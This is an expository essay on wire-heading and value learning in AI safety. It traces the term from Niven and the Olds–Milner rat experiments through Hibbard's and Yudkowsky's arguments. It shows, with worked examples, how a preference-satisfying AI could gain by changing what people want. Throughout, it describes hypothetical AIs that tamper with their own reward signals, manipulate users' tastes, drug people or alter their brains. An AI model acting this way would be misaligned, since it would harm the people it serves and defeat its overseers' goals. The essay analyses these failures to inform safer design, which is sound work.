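# Wire-heading and the incentive to make human preferences easy to satisfy

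## What wire-heading and value learning mean

Wire-heading is the production of pleasure, satisfaction or reward by acting directly on the mechanism that registers it, without bringing about the things that would normally trigger that mechanism. The standard example is an electrode in the brain's reward circuits. In AI safety research, the word also refers to a way a well-meant instruction might go wrong. An AI tasked with giving people what they want could succeed by making their wants easier to satisfy, instead of changing the world to fit the wants they already have. A person who wanted only electrical stimulation of the reward circuits would be extremely easy to satisfy. Whether an AI would have any reason to change people in this way, and what could prevent it, depends on how its designers specify its goal.

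### Where the word comes from

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, explains wire-heading by imagining a counter inside an agent's head that shows how satisfied the agent is with its situation. Normally the counter rises when the agent achieves something. Wire-heading is reaching inside and turning the counter up by hand.

Larry Niven coined the word "wire-heading" in a 1969 short story to describe running electricity into the brain's pleasure centres, according to *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* by Herd, Read and colleagues. His inspiration was a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. Later writers extended the word to any modification of a reward system that defeats the system's original function. By that definition, euphoric drugs are the most common real case.

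The term "wire-heading" now has three uses, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. In Niven's sense, people do it to themselves. Computer scientists more often mean something that an AI does to itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as an agent manipulating the apparatus that measures its reward, and classes it as a special case of reward hacking, the wider practice of exploiting flaws in a reward function. *AIXIjs* (2017), a piece of software for showing how idealised learning agents behave, includes a small demonstration. An agent moves around a grid and earns modest rewards by following the rules. One tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later observation arrives with the largest reward the program can safely represent, about 10^16, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules.

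In the remaining use of the term, an AI wire-heads people. AISafety.info's example is a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin, or finds some other way to produce good feelings while leaving out most of what makes life worth living. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) also distinguishes this kind of wire-heading, which happens to the user, from wire-heading of the machine. From here on, "wire-heading" means an AI doing this to people unless stated otherwise.

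### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure, usefulness, or anything else in particular. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives the usual reason for describing an AI's goals this way, which is that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent whose preferences break these conditions can't use them to choose a best outcome.

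Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, so they weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the chance that *a* leads to *o* multiplied by the utility of *o*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a drone has to bring someone a sandwich. The person is at work with probability 0.7 and at home with probability 0.3. A delivered sandwich has utility 10 and an undelivered one has utility 0. Flying to the office has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and flying to the house has an expected utility of 3. Now suppose the drone can also phone first to ask where the person is, but the interruption reduces utility by 1. Phoning and then flying to the right place has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, which is higher than the expected utility of either flight without phoning.

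A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might meet, such as "phone, then fly to the place the person names". A maximiser adopts whichever policy has the highest expected utility, even if that policy would look odd to the people who wrote the utility function.

The difference between reward and utility matters for wire-heading. For many purposes, reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings are equivalent to utility functions, and Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* treats them that way. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, the system receives a number after each step, its reward, and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Utility depends on how the world turns out, while reward is a signal sent to the system, and something can interfere with that signal before it arrives.

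Herd and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Someone offers you an implant that will make every moment ecstatic and profound, with none of the drawbacks of drugs, and that switches off for long enough to let you eat and sleep. You would accept if you decided by adding up future reward, but refuse if you decided by what the implant would do for your current goals, because you would stop pursuing them. Many researchers conclude that a system maximising a fixed goal would leave its own reward mechanism alone. Herd and colleagues are not fully convinced, partly because checking every decision against a complete forecast of the world may require too much computation for any real system to do consistently.

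Even if the conclusion holds, it doesn't protect people from an AI whose fixed goal is human happiness. Putting an electrode in a human brain changes the outside world in a way that advances the AI's current goal, and the AI can do this without altering its own circuits. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proposes building agents that cannot gain control of their own reward signals, but that remedy doesn't address this case either. The two problems overlap when the reward comes from human feedback, because the person giving the feedback is then part of the system that measures reward, and an AI that tampers with that person also tampers with its own reward.

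### Goals that name a feeling

Two kinds of instruction could lead an AI to wire-head people. One kind tells the AI to produce a particular feeling or an outward sign of it, such as happiness or smiling. The other tells it to bring about whatever people want, without specifying what that is.

The best-known proposal to build an AI around a feeling is Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions rather than rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness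 reinforced a machine's behaviour and human unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions to choose their actions. Hibbard himself noticed that a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

A degenerate optimum is an outcome that scores highest on the stated goal but lacks what people set the goal to secure. For example, if a call centre wants customers' problems solved quickly and ranks its staff by how short their calls are, an employee who hangs up on every caller will rank first without solving any problems.

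*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why strong optimisers should be expected to produce such outcomes. Soares asks the reader to measure possible worlds by how many human-shaped objects look happy, how big those objects are on average, and how much they matter morally. In almost all of human experience so far, the happy-looking objects have been people, about two metres tall and of full moral weight. Hibbard's goal specifies only the number. A system that pursues it has no reason to preserve the other two quantities, and it can reach the largest numbers with small, easily made objects that matter very little, which Soares expects to be mass-produced animatronics. The instructions contain no information about size or moral worth, so on his account the machine has not misread them. Real search procedures already find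 solutions of this sort. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit and got a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had made a more extreme version of the objection in a 2006 draft book chapter. He suggested that if a recogniser trained on smiling faces also accepted a tiny picture of a smiley, a superintelligence built on it might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face. In a mailing-list message, Hibbard also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the machine would keep updating what it counted as happiness,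 guided by the agreement of the humans it recognised.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from his own aims. He used a story about an army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, though he later admitted in *Magical Categories* that he could not trace the story to a source. All the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to spot clouds. A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. Any set of labelled examples fits a vast number of concepts, so if the examples included no molecular smiley, the labels alone do not determine whether one counts as a smile.

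The argument continues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which retells it and repeats the reply that reducing happiness to a count of smileys can hardly be a sign of intelligence. But a system can understand what people meant without aiming at it. Soares makes a good comparison with people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake. Hibbard's point about the recogniser itself is stronger. How badly a trained classifier handles unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and a good enough classifier would reject the smileys.

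But the objection holds even if the AI has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, as Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks well behaved. Once it is strong enough, it can force real human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. In Nick Bostrom's version, the AI paralyses people's facial muscles. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) puts this version first in a list of six such cases.

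Nor do exceptions help much. Require that the emotions belong to actual humans, Soares suggests, and the system drugs the humans. Forbid drugs, and it moves to the nearest route still open, such as manipulating the pleasure centres of the brain directly. So a goal that names a feeling, once its authors have closed off the fakes, arrives at wire-heading in the literal sense. (A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, might not call this outcome degenerate at all.)

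### Goals that name whatever people want

Each exception in that series is another attempt to write down what people care about, and Soares doubts that anyone could finish the list. He adopts Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex, meaning that they can't be reduced to a simple principle, and fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all of the value. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in video either, but engineers can train a system to do it, and value learning takes the same approach to goals. A value learner is an AI that is uncertain what people value, infers it from evidence and acts on the inference. Hibbard had come round to a similar position by 2014, arguing in his book that humans cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules and that machines should learn them statistically.

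*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) rejects the premise that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things as means to other things (a flu vaccination for staying well, for example), so a machine that has learned some of a person's values can infer others, including their attitude to catastrophes that have never happened. If this is right, learning values takes less evidence than pessimists fear. It doesn't support writing values out by hand, because the machine must still elicit some values from a person before it can infer others.

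Daniel Dewey gave value learning an early formal statement in 2011, which LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry on a discussion site, quotes. Designers do not give the agent one utility function. They give it a pool of candidates and a way of assigning each candidate a probability in the light of the agent's interaction history, that is, everything it has observed and done. The agent then rates an action by averaging twice, over the histories *h* that might follow and over the candidates:

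EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(Uᵢ | h) × Uᵢ(h)

*Value learners & wireheading* uses the sandwich drone to illustrate this scheme. One candidate utility function rewards delivery to the office and another rewards delivery to the house. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the sums are the same as before, but the phone call is now evidence about which utility function is correct. The formula uses the probabilities that would hold after the history in question, so the drone can take into account that it will know more after asking.

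A value learner also uses human approval differently from a reinforcement learner. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose owner sometimes says "friendly". A reinforcement learner tries to get the owner to say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue to what the owner cares about, and may do things it does not expect the owner to praise if the values it has inferred support them.

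This looks much safer than Hibbard's original plan because people supply the content of the goal, and most people do not want paralysed faces or forced heroin. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* observes that most of us would currently dislike every case on its list. It seems that an AI that had learned this would give those outcomes a low score, so nobody would need to forbid each one.

Value learning is vulnerable because an AI can change what people want. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is acquiring others, and these affect how likely it is to try to manipulate the process. Soares describes a system that models its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model and rates outcomes by them. He warns that it may give high ratings to actions that make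 those preferences easier to fulfil. Hibbard came to the same worry about his own design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's "long-term life satisfaction" would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Soares cites this note as an admission of the animatronics problem, but Hibbard did not concede that problem there. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, and now moot as well.

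## The argument that a preference-satisfier would change preferences

In May 2007, five years before Hibbard's admission, a contributor called DanielLC put the problem in a general form on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If the right thing to do is to make people's preferences and the universe coincide, he asked, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences? Dai (2010) quotes the question in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* and applies it to a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had already built a full argument on the same idea in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008).

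### Yudkowsky's table

The essay replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether "I should do X" means, for Yudkowsky, "I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky answers by describing an AI that runs on the principle "Do what I want", where "I" is its programmer. He grants that the design has escaped cruder failures, such as covering the universe with paperclips. It really does score the world by whether the programmer has what the programmer wants:

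| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

Yudkowsky doesn't state a scoring rule, but the numbers fit a simple one. Each unit earns two points if the programmer wants it strongly, one if weakly, and none if not at all. The AI scores zero for making Y while the programmer still wants X, so it can't simply substitute a product of its own choosing. It also scores zero for changing the programmer's desire while leaving the world full of X. These zeros would probably reassure a designer checking the table. But to get from 20 to 60, the AI has to both change the desire and make Y, and the table includes no penalty for doing so.

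If X is hard to obtain, the AI will make the programmer strongly want something easy to create and then create a lot of it. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms, because they are highly stable. He says that this "destroys the world". Under the rule above, every extra atom is worth two more points, so the AI would never have a reason to stop making them.

One reader commented that bliss from iron atoms sounded fine. The reader disagreed that the outcome would be bad, but did not dispute that the AI would bring it about.

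### Three patches that leave the score alone

The programmer could try to repair this design by capping the utility function, or by making the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. The AI would then no longer favour sixty points' worth of iron just because of the number of points. But expected utility also depends on probability, so Yudkowsky points out that the AI still does better if the programmer wants something it can supply with near certainty.

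Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the score be 1 if the programmer ends up with what the programmer then wants, and 0 otherwise. The AI has a 70% chance of satisfying the present want. It could instead try to change the want, which would succeed 95% of the time, and then satisfy the new want with probability 99.9%:

Leave the want alone: 0.70

Change the want, then satisfy the new one: 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949

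This calculation treats a failed attempt to change the want as a total loss, so the attempt has to succeed slightly more than 70% of the time to be worth making. If the AI could go back to the original want after failing, the second plan would be worth about 0.949 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.984, and even a 1% chance of changing the want would be worth taking if trying had no other downside. But an AI that could satisfy the present want 96% of the time, and would lose everything if the attempt failed, should leave the programmer alone. So under a ceiling, the AI no longer gains from producing enormous quantities of iron, but it can still gain from making people want things it can reliably deliver.

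Another idea is to forbid the AI to modify the programmer. Yudkowsky objects that talking to people modifies them, so the AI couldn't talk to the programmer at all. For example, a doctor who explains a drug's side effects may change whether the patient wants the drug. The rule would also forbid the sandwich drone's phone call, and a value learner that can't ask questions has lost one of its main ways of learning.

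The remaining option is to ban particular methods, such as drugs or surgery. Yudkowsky expects the AI to look for loopholes, as in Soares's series of exceptions to the goal of happiness. Even if a rule permitted only true statements, the AI could still choose which truths to tell and when. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky accepts that learning a fact is a legitimate way to change one's mind and that receiving a drug is not. He adds that a superintelligence could search an enormous number of sequences of arguments, and that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they heard things.

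Yudkowsky's conclusion that flawed designs of this kind generally can't be patched seems too strong. All three patches leave the score unchanged and try to limit what the AI does, or gains, by acting on it. Two of his readers proposed changing what the AI scores. One would hold the programmer's desire constant and let only the state of the world vary. The other would define human values by events from before the AI was switched on, and remarked that this "sure looks like a patch". Either change would remove the incentive in the table, because making the programmer want iron would no longer raise the score, though the AI might then keep serving wants that people had outgrown.

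### The two calculators

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that the AI is answering the wrong question, which he illustrates with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, a Type 1 calculator computes 2 + 3, and the only correct output is 5. A Type 2 calculator computes what it will itself output when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct, even 9.

The "Do what I want" AI is built like Type 2. Whatever it gets the programmer to want becomes what it ought to supply. Yudkowsky argues that people are more like Type 1. We ask what will keep our friends from getting hurt, or how we can all have more fun, and altering our brains wouldn't change the answers. If we thought any future was good as long as its inhabitants wanted what they had, we would happily let an AI make us want something easy to supply.

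A reader doubted that people are so firmly against this, since some people study ascetic philosophies and many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change what they want as a means but keep their ends. That seems right about the pill, since a person who takes it probably does so because they already want to be healthy. It is less clearly right about ascetics, some of whom may be trying to give up ends as well.

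Ord asked what the fixed question is supposed to be for someone like Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Is her question about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. In his view, a person's values already include some standards for how they may change. An argument could therefore legitimately change what Mary values, but an AI that reprogrammed her brain would be harming her. So Yudkowsky is not proposing that an AI should simply serve whatever people want today.

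### Fixed and moving targets

The following notation shows what these writers' examples have in common, though none of the writers uses it. Let *w* be a state of the world, excluding what people in it want. Let *p* be a preference state, which is what people want at a given time. The number S(w, p) measures how well *w* satisfies *p*.

A fixed-target objective scores every outcome by one preference state settled in advance, p₀. The best score available is

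max over w of S(w, p₀)

A moving-target objective scores each outcome by whatever preferences people have in that outcome. If the AI can affect those preferences, it searches over both quantities, and the best score available is

max over w and p of S(w, p)

The second maximum is never lower than the first, so long as p₀ is among the preference states the AI can bring about or leave in place. If w* is the world that scores highest under p₀, the wider search also includes the pair (w*, p₀), with the same score. The second maximum is higher than the first whenever some other pair scores higher than this one. In Yudkowsky's table, p₀ is the weak desire for X. With p₀ fixed, the possible scores are 20 and 0, so the maximum is 20. If the desire can vary, the maximum is 60.

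The inequality alone does not give the AI a reason to change anyone's preferences, because the two maxima may be equal. The condition on p₀ can also fail, because preferences change without an AI's influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in the environment as causes. If people's preferences will move away from p₀ whatever the AI does, the highest score it can reach may be lower than the one p₀ would have allowed.

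S(w, p) also does not depend on how people came to have the preferences *p*. Its value is the same whether people formed those preferences by reflection or an AI installed them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people want.

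If most people want not to be changed, an AI that satisfies preferences would have to respect this under a fixed target, because the wish is part of p₀. Under a moving target, the wish counts only if people still have it in the outcome, so the AI can either satisfy it or remove it, just as it can with the desire for X.

Hibbard encountered the same structure when he tried to turn human values into a utility function. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he first rates a possible future z′ by using a model of each person *d*, as they would be in z′, to value their life there. He writes this as u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), where h_d(z′) is the person's life in that future and u_d(z′) is their values in it. Because z′ determines both the life being valued and the values used to judge it, the agent has the same motive to modify people that Hibbard found in his 2001 design. A drawing in his 2014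 book shows an AI that earns rewards for helping a human and then operates on the human's brain so that the rewards arrive whether it helps or not. Replacing u_d(z′) with the person's values at the start keeps the standard for judging futures fixed.

Preferences can also change because the population changes. Dai considers an AI that adds up the satisfaction of everyone who exists in a given history of the world. Such an AI might persuade us to be happier with things as they are, or it might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy. For this reason, Hibbard fixes both the list of people and their values in advance.

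The argument also applies to AIs that follow instructions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, warns that designers who tell an AI to maximise a quantity that includes an interaction with the user have told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI designed to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the formula treats the instructions as a constant, the AI can raise this probability only by getting better at the job, but if they are a variable inside the formula, it can also try to get easier instructions. An office assistant scored on the share of requests it completes would score higher if its users stopped asking for legal briefs and asked only for short emails. The formula doesn't have to mention happiness or desire, so a designer could make this mistake without noticing any connection with wire-heading.

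### Moving in the direction preferences point

An AI would find these maxima by comparing finished outcomes. It could instead follow preferences more modestly, by moving the world at each moment in the direction people currently prefer. Whether it then has any reason to change those preferences depends on how far ahead it looks and which preferences it uses to evaluate later steps.

Suppose a music service has a listener who likes new recordings by live musicians, and it scores 5 points a day by playing them. The service can also generate unlimited ambient loops, and it would score 9 points a day by playing those to a listener who liked them. It can give this listener a taste for loops by playing them for one day, which scores 0 because the listener doesn't want them yet.

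A service that plans only one day ahead, and scores that day by the listener's present taste, compares 5 with 0 and plays the live recordings. It makes the same comparison every morning, so it never has a reason to change the taste. Even so, a month of similar recordings could narrow the taste, and the service would then follow the narrower taste although it never aimed to narrow it.

Now suppose that the service plans ten days ahead and scores each day by the taste the listener has on that day. Live recordings give 10 × 5 = 50. One unwelcome day followed by nine days of loops gives 0 + 9 × 9 = 81. With a two-day plan, live recordings score higher, 10 to 9, but with a three-day plan the loops score higher, 18 to 15. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a system optimising the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence the user's later states,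 because that makes later rewards easier to obtain.

Planning ahead creates this incentive only if the service scores future days by the taste the listener will have then. If it plans for ten days but scores all of them by the listener's taste on the first day, the loops are worth nothing and it keeps playing live recordings. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a close parallel in agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that evaluates the future by its future utility function has a motive to adopt one that gives higher scores. If it uses its current utility function instead, a rewrite changes only what later versions of the agent will do and does not itself raise the score.

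Dai argues that an AI's goal would be unstable if, to avoid the problem, it judged the future by present preferences and updated them before every decision. On Monday the AI judges the whole future by the preferences of the people alive on Monday. It can foresee that on Tuesday it will start serving a slightly different population, which is a mistake by Monday's standard. It would therefore rewrite itself to serve Monday's people permanently.

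In a comment on the post, Mitchell Porter replied that only a badly programmed AI would do so. "Current utility function" could mean a goal that refers to whoever is alive at the time or one that always refers to the people alive on Monday. He is right that these are different functions, but his reading doesn't obviously help with the problem of an AI steering people's preferences. If Tuesday's score depends on Tuesday's preferences, and the AI plans on Monday to maximize the total score, it is in the same position as the music service with its ten-day plan.

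### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises, each of which could be false of a particular AI system. Even if one is false, the system might still change people's preferences for some other reason.

1. *The AI's score uses the preferences people have in the outcome.* This is what makes the target move. If the score uses preferences from before the AI acted, making the programmer want iron earns nothing.

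2. *The AI can change those preferences.* Hal Finney, commenting on Dai's post, thought there were probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, so that an AI which tried to talk us into contentment wouldn't be a disaster. Dai answered that the AI would modify us physically instead. That answer assumes a very powerful AI. For weaker systems Finney's point has more force, although the music service needs only a modest change in one listener's taste.

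3. *Some preference within the AI's reach scores higher after costs.* The costs include the effort of changing people, poor scores while they are changing, and the risk that they resist or switch the AI off. With the probabilities used earlier, changing the want was worthwhile when the AI had a 70% chance of satisfying the present one, but not when it had a 96% chance and a failed attempt would lose everything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a system which can influence people cheaply will often have an incentive to change them.

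4. *Satisfaction is comparable across preferences.* Yudkowsky's table puts a weak desire for X and a strong desire for Y on one scale, and the AI needs some such scale to prefer 60 to 20. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* points out that a designer who rescaled the candidate utility functions could change which one the AI wanted people to adopt, even though the rescaling would make no difference to an AI that couldn't influence them.

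5. *The AI plans for its score.* An incentive exists when some behaviour would raise the score, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* stresses that a system need not act on it. The system has to find the behaviour and choose it because of its effect on the score, and a system trained with a score may not do that.

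## Which preferences are easiest to satisfy

The argument holds only if the AI could give people some unspecified preference that scores higher than their present ones. Wire-heading is the usual candidate, since a craving for electric current seems about as easy to satisfy as any preference could be. But "easy" can mean at least five things, and the relevant one depends on how the designers defined the score. Some natural definitions don't lead to wire-heading.

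### Five kinds of ease

Some preferences take few resources to satisfy. A glass of tap water, for example, takes far fewer to supply than a private moon. Others are certain to be satisfied, such as the desire for the sun to rise tomorrow. Intensity isn't strictly a kind of ease, but satisfying one intense preference may earn an AI as many points as satisfying many weak ones. Some preferences are also simple to describe. "Current through this wire" takes four words, while nobody has managed to write down everything that makes a marriage go well. Finally, the AI may find a preference easy to infer or predict, like the order of a customer who has eaten the same lunch every day for ten years.

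These properties often occur together, which is probably why people seldom distinguish them, but they can occur separately. A parent's wish for a missing child to come home is intense and simple to describe, but no amount of money can guarantee that it will be fulfilled. A wish for a fair coin to land heads costs nothing to fulfil but fails half the time. When someone chooses between tea and coffee on a whim, their preference is cheap to satisfy but hard to predict.

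Each property pays under a different scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | What it rewards | Preferences it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the strength of every satisfied want | Intensity and cheapness | Strong wants for things that cost little |
| Probability that people get what they want | Certainty | Wants that the world already satisfies |
| Count only frustrated wants, as losses | Absence of unmet wants | No wants |
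| Accuracy in predicting people's choices | Predictability | Uniform people with fixed habits |
| Satisfaction minus a penalty for complicated goals | Short descriptions | One want that takes few words to state |

Few designers would write a penalty for complex preferences into an AI's score, so simplicity usually matters indirectly. An AI can use a voltmeter to confirm that it has satisfied a desire for electrical current, but it is much harder to be confident that it has satisfied a desire for a good marriage. A value learner may also start with a bias towards simple explanations of what people do, and people with simple wants would fit those explanations better.

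### Four people compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose an AI can leave one person in any of four conditions. In the first, the person keeps their ten present wants, each of strength 5, and the AI can satisfy each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In the second, the AI replaces those wants with a single craving for brain stimulation, of strength 100, which it can keep supplied with probability 0.98 rather than 1, because wires break and wounds become infected. In the third, the person is content, with ten wants of strength 1, each for something that is already the case. In the fourth, the person has no wants.

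| Condition | Expected strength satisfied | Chance that every want is satisfied | Expected strength frustrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present wants | 40 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Craving for stimulation | 98 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Contentment | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| No wants | 0 | 1, if wanting nothing counts as success | 0 |

If the AI adds up the strength of satisfied wants, the craving easily scores highest. This result depends on the example's unstated assumption that one brain can hold only so much craving. When a want is for more and more of some object, the score depends mainly on how few resources each object takes. Say the AI has 1,000 units of resources and wire-heading takes 50 units a person. It can wire-head 20 people and score 1,960. If it instead used everything on objects that take 0.01 units each and earn 2 points each, like the iron atoms in Yudkowsky's example, it would score 200,000.

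The result also depends on adding strengths linearly. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why animals and machines don't wire-head themselves more often, suggests that a learner without boredom or diminishing returns may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. He is discussing a learner's own rewards, but designers could also build diminishing returns into a score for satisfying people. If each want counted for the square root of its strength, the craving would be worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and the person's present wants 10 × 0.8 × 2.24, or about 17.9. The AI would then score higher with the present wants than with the craving. It would still have a reason to change people, because it would score even higher if they had many moderate wants that it could satisfy more reliably.

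Under the probability rule, contentment scores higher than wire-heading whatever the particular numbers, with one possible exception. Let *c* be a preference state that every available world satisfies completely. If the score S(w, p) can't exceed 1, then S(w, c) = 1 for every available world w, and no other preference state can do better. Wire-heading can tie with contentment only if the supply of current never fails. Preferences about settled facts have the same advantage as contentment. If a person's only wish is that Rome should have fallen, that wish is satisfied whatever happens, so the AI has nothing left to do.

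A person with no wants logically has everything they want, so a careless formula for this rule would assign the maximum score. A designer who noticed this could require at least one want, but the AI could meet that requirement with the wish about Rome.

### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended antifrustrationism, a view of human welfare on which having a satisfied want is no better than not having the want at all. On this view, frustration is bad, and satisfying a want is good only because it prevents frustration. In his best-known example, someone paints a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Fehige thinks this does Kate no good.

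Kate's case has the same structure as the last row of Yudkowsky's table, where the AI has installed a want and provided the thing wanted. An AI that counted only frustrated wants would gain nothing by doing this, since the programmer has none before or after. Antifrustrationism therefore removes the reason to install strong wants, but not the reason to delete ones that are hard to satisfy.

In the invented comparison, the contented person and the person with no wants both have zero frustration. But if each of the contented person's ten wants had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going unmet, that person's expected frustration would be 0.01, while the other's would still be zero. So an AI that scored people this way would tend to remove wants, starting with the ones it found hardest to satisfy.

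Fehige was not proposing a goal for a machine, and his view doesn't obviously support deleting people's wants. He holds that a new want brings no benefit, but it doesn't follow that deleting an old one is as good as fulfilling it. A moving-target objective scores the two equally because it doesn't count wants the AI has deleted.

### What happened to the rats

Whether a craving for stimulation would score 98 in a comparison like the one above depends on what stimulation does to a brain. Much of wire-heading's reputation comes from one experiment on rats. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of later research, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received a pulse of current. Nobody definitively verified where the tip of the electrode was, but an x-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, a region in the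 middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus.

Olds and Milner (1954) then reported a controlled test in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. SimpleStudy's student revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, describe the design. The experimenters implanted electrodes at different sites in 15 male rats and let them recover for three days. They then put each rat in a box with a lever that sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to its electrode. On each day of testing, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

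The four rats with electrodes in the septal area responded in 75–92% of the intervals while the current was on, and in 6–21% after it was turned off. The rates were 71% and 9% for one rat with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract, and 36–37% and 9–10% for two with electrodes in the cingulate region. Most other sites had little effect, and some seem to have repelled the animals. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never responded while the current was on, then responded in 21–31% of the intervals after it was turned off. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the original paper on such sites: "animals do everything possible to avoid stimulation."

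So current in the brain is not rewarding in general, and the striking result comes from only a few animals. Olds and Milner still thought that its control over behaviour might exceed that of any reward previously used in animal experiments. If anything, the scoring method understates the effect, because a rat that pressed once in 30 seconds counted the same as one that pressed forty times. In Olds's later work, some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

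An AI scored on prediction would rank the medial geniculate rats above the septal rats. A forecaster who always predicted that a septal rat would press the lever in the next 30 seconds would have been right 75–92% of the time, but one who always predicted that a medial geniculate rat wouldn't press would have been right every time. Lever pressing is only a small part of a rat's behaviour, but the example shows that accurate prediction has no particular connection with giving the animal something it wants.

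The rats' behaviour doesn't show that they ever had enough, either. In a 48-hour test, Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus stimulated themselves until exhausted, while rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Hunger declines as an animal eats, but the want that hypothalamic stimulation created apparently didn't decline as the rat received more stimulation.

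### What happened to the patients

Human cases should help show whether brain stimulation satisfies, because people can describe how it feels. The best-known cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans who gave some of his patients buttons to control their own electrodes. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his early report on two of them, found that patients would stimulate some regions at a high frequency for reasons other than pleasure, so frequent button presses don't necessarily indicate pleasure.

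Heath's most famous patient was B-19, a 24-year-old man with a history of depression and suicidal thoughts. The case is now notorious partly because Heath also wanted to change the man's sexual orientation. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* says that B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in one three-hour session (about once every seven seconds) and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)".

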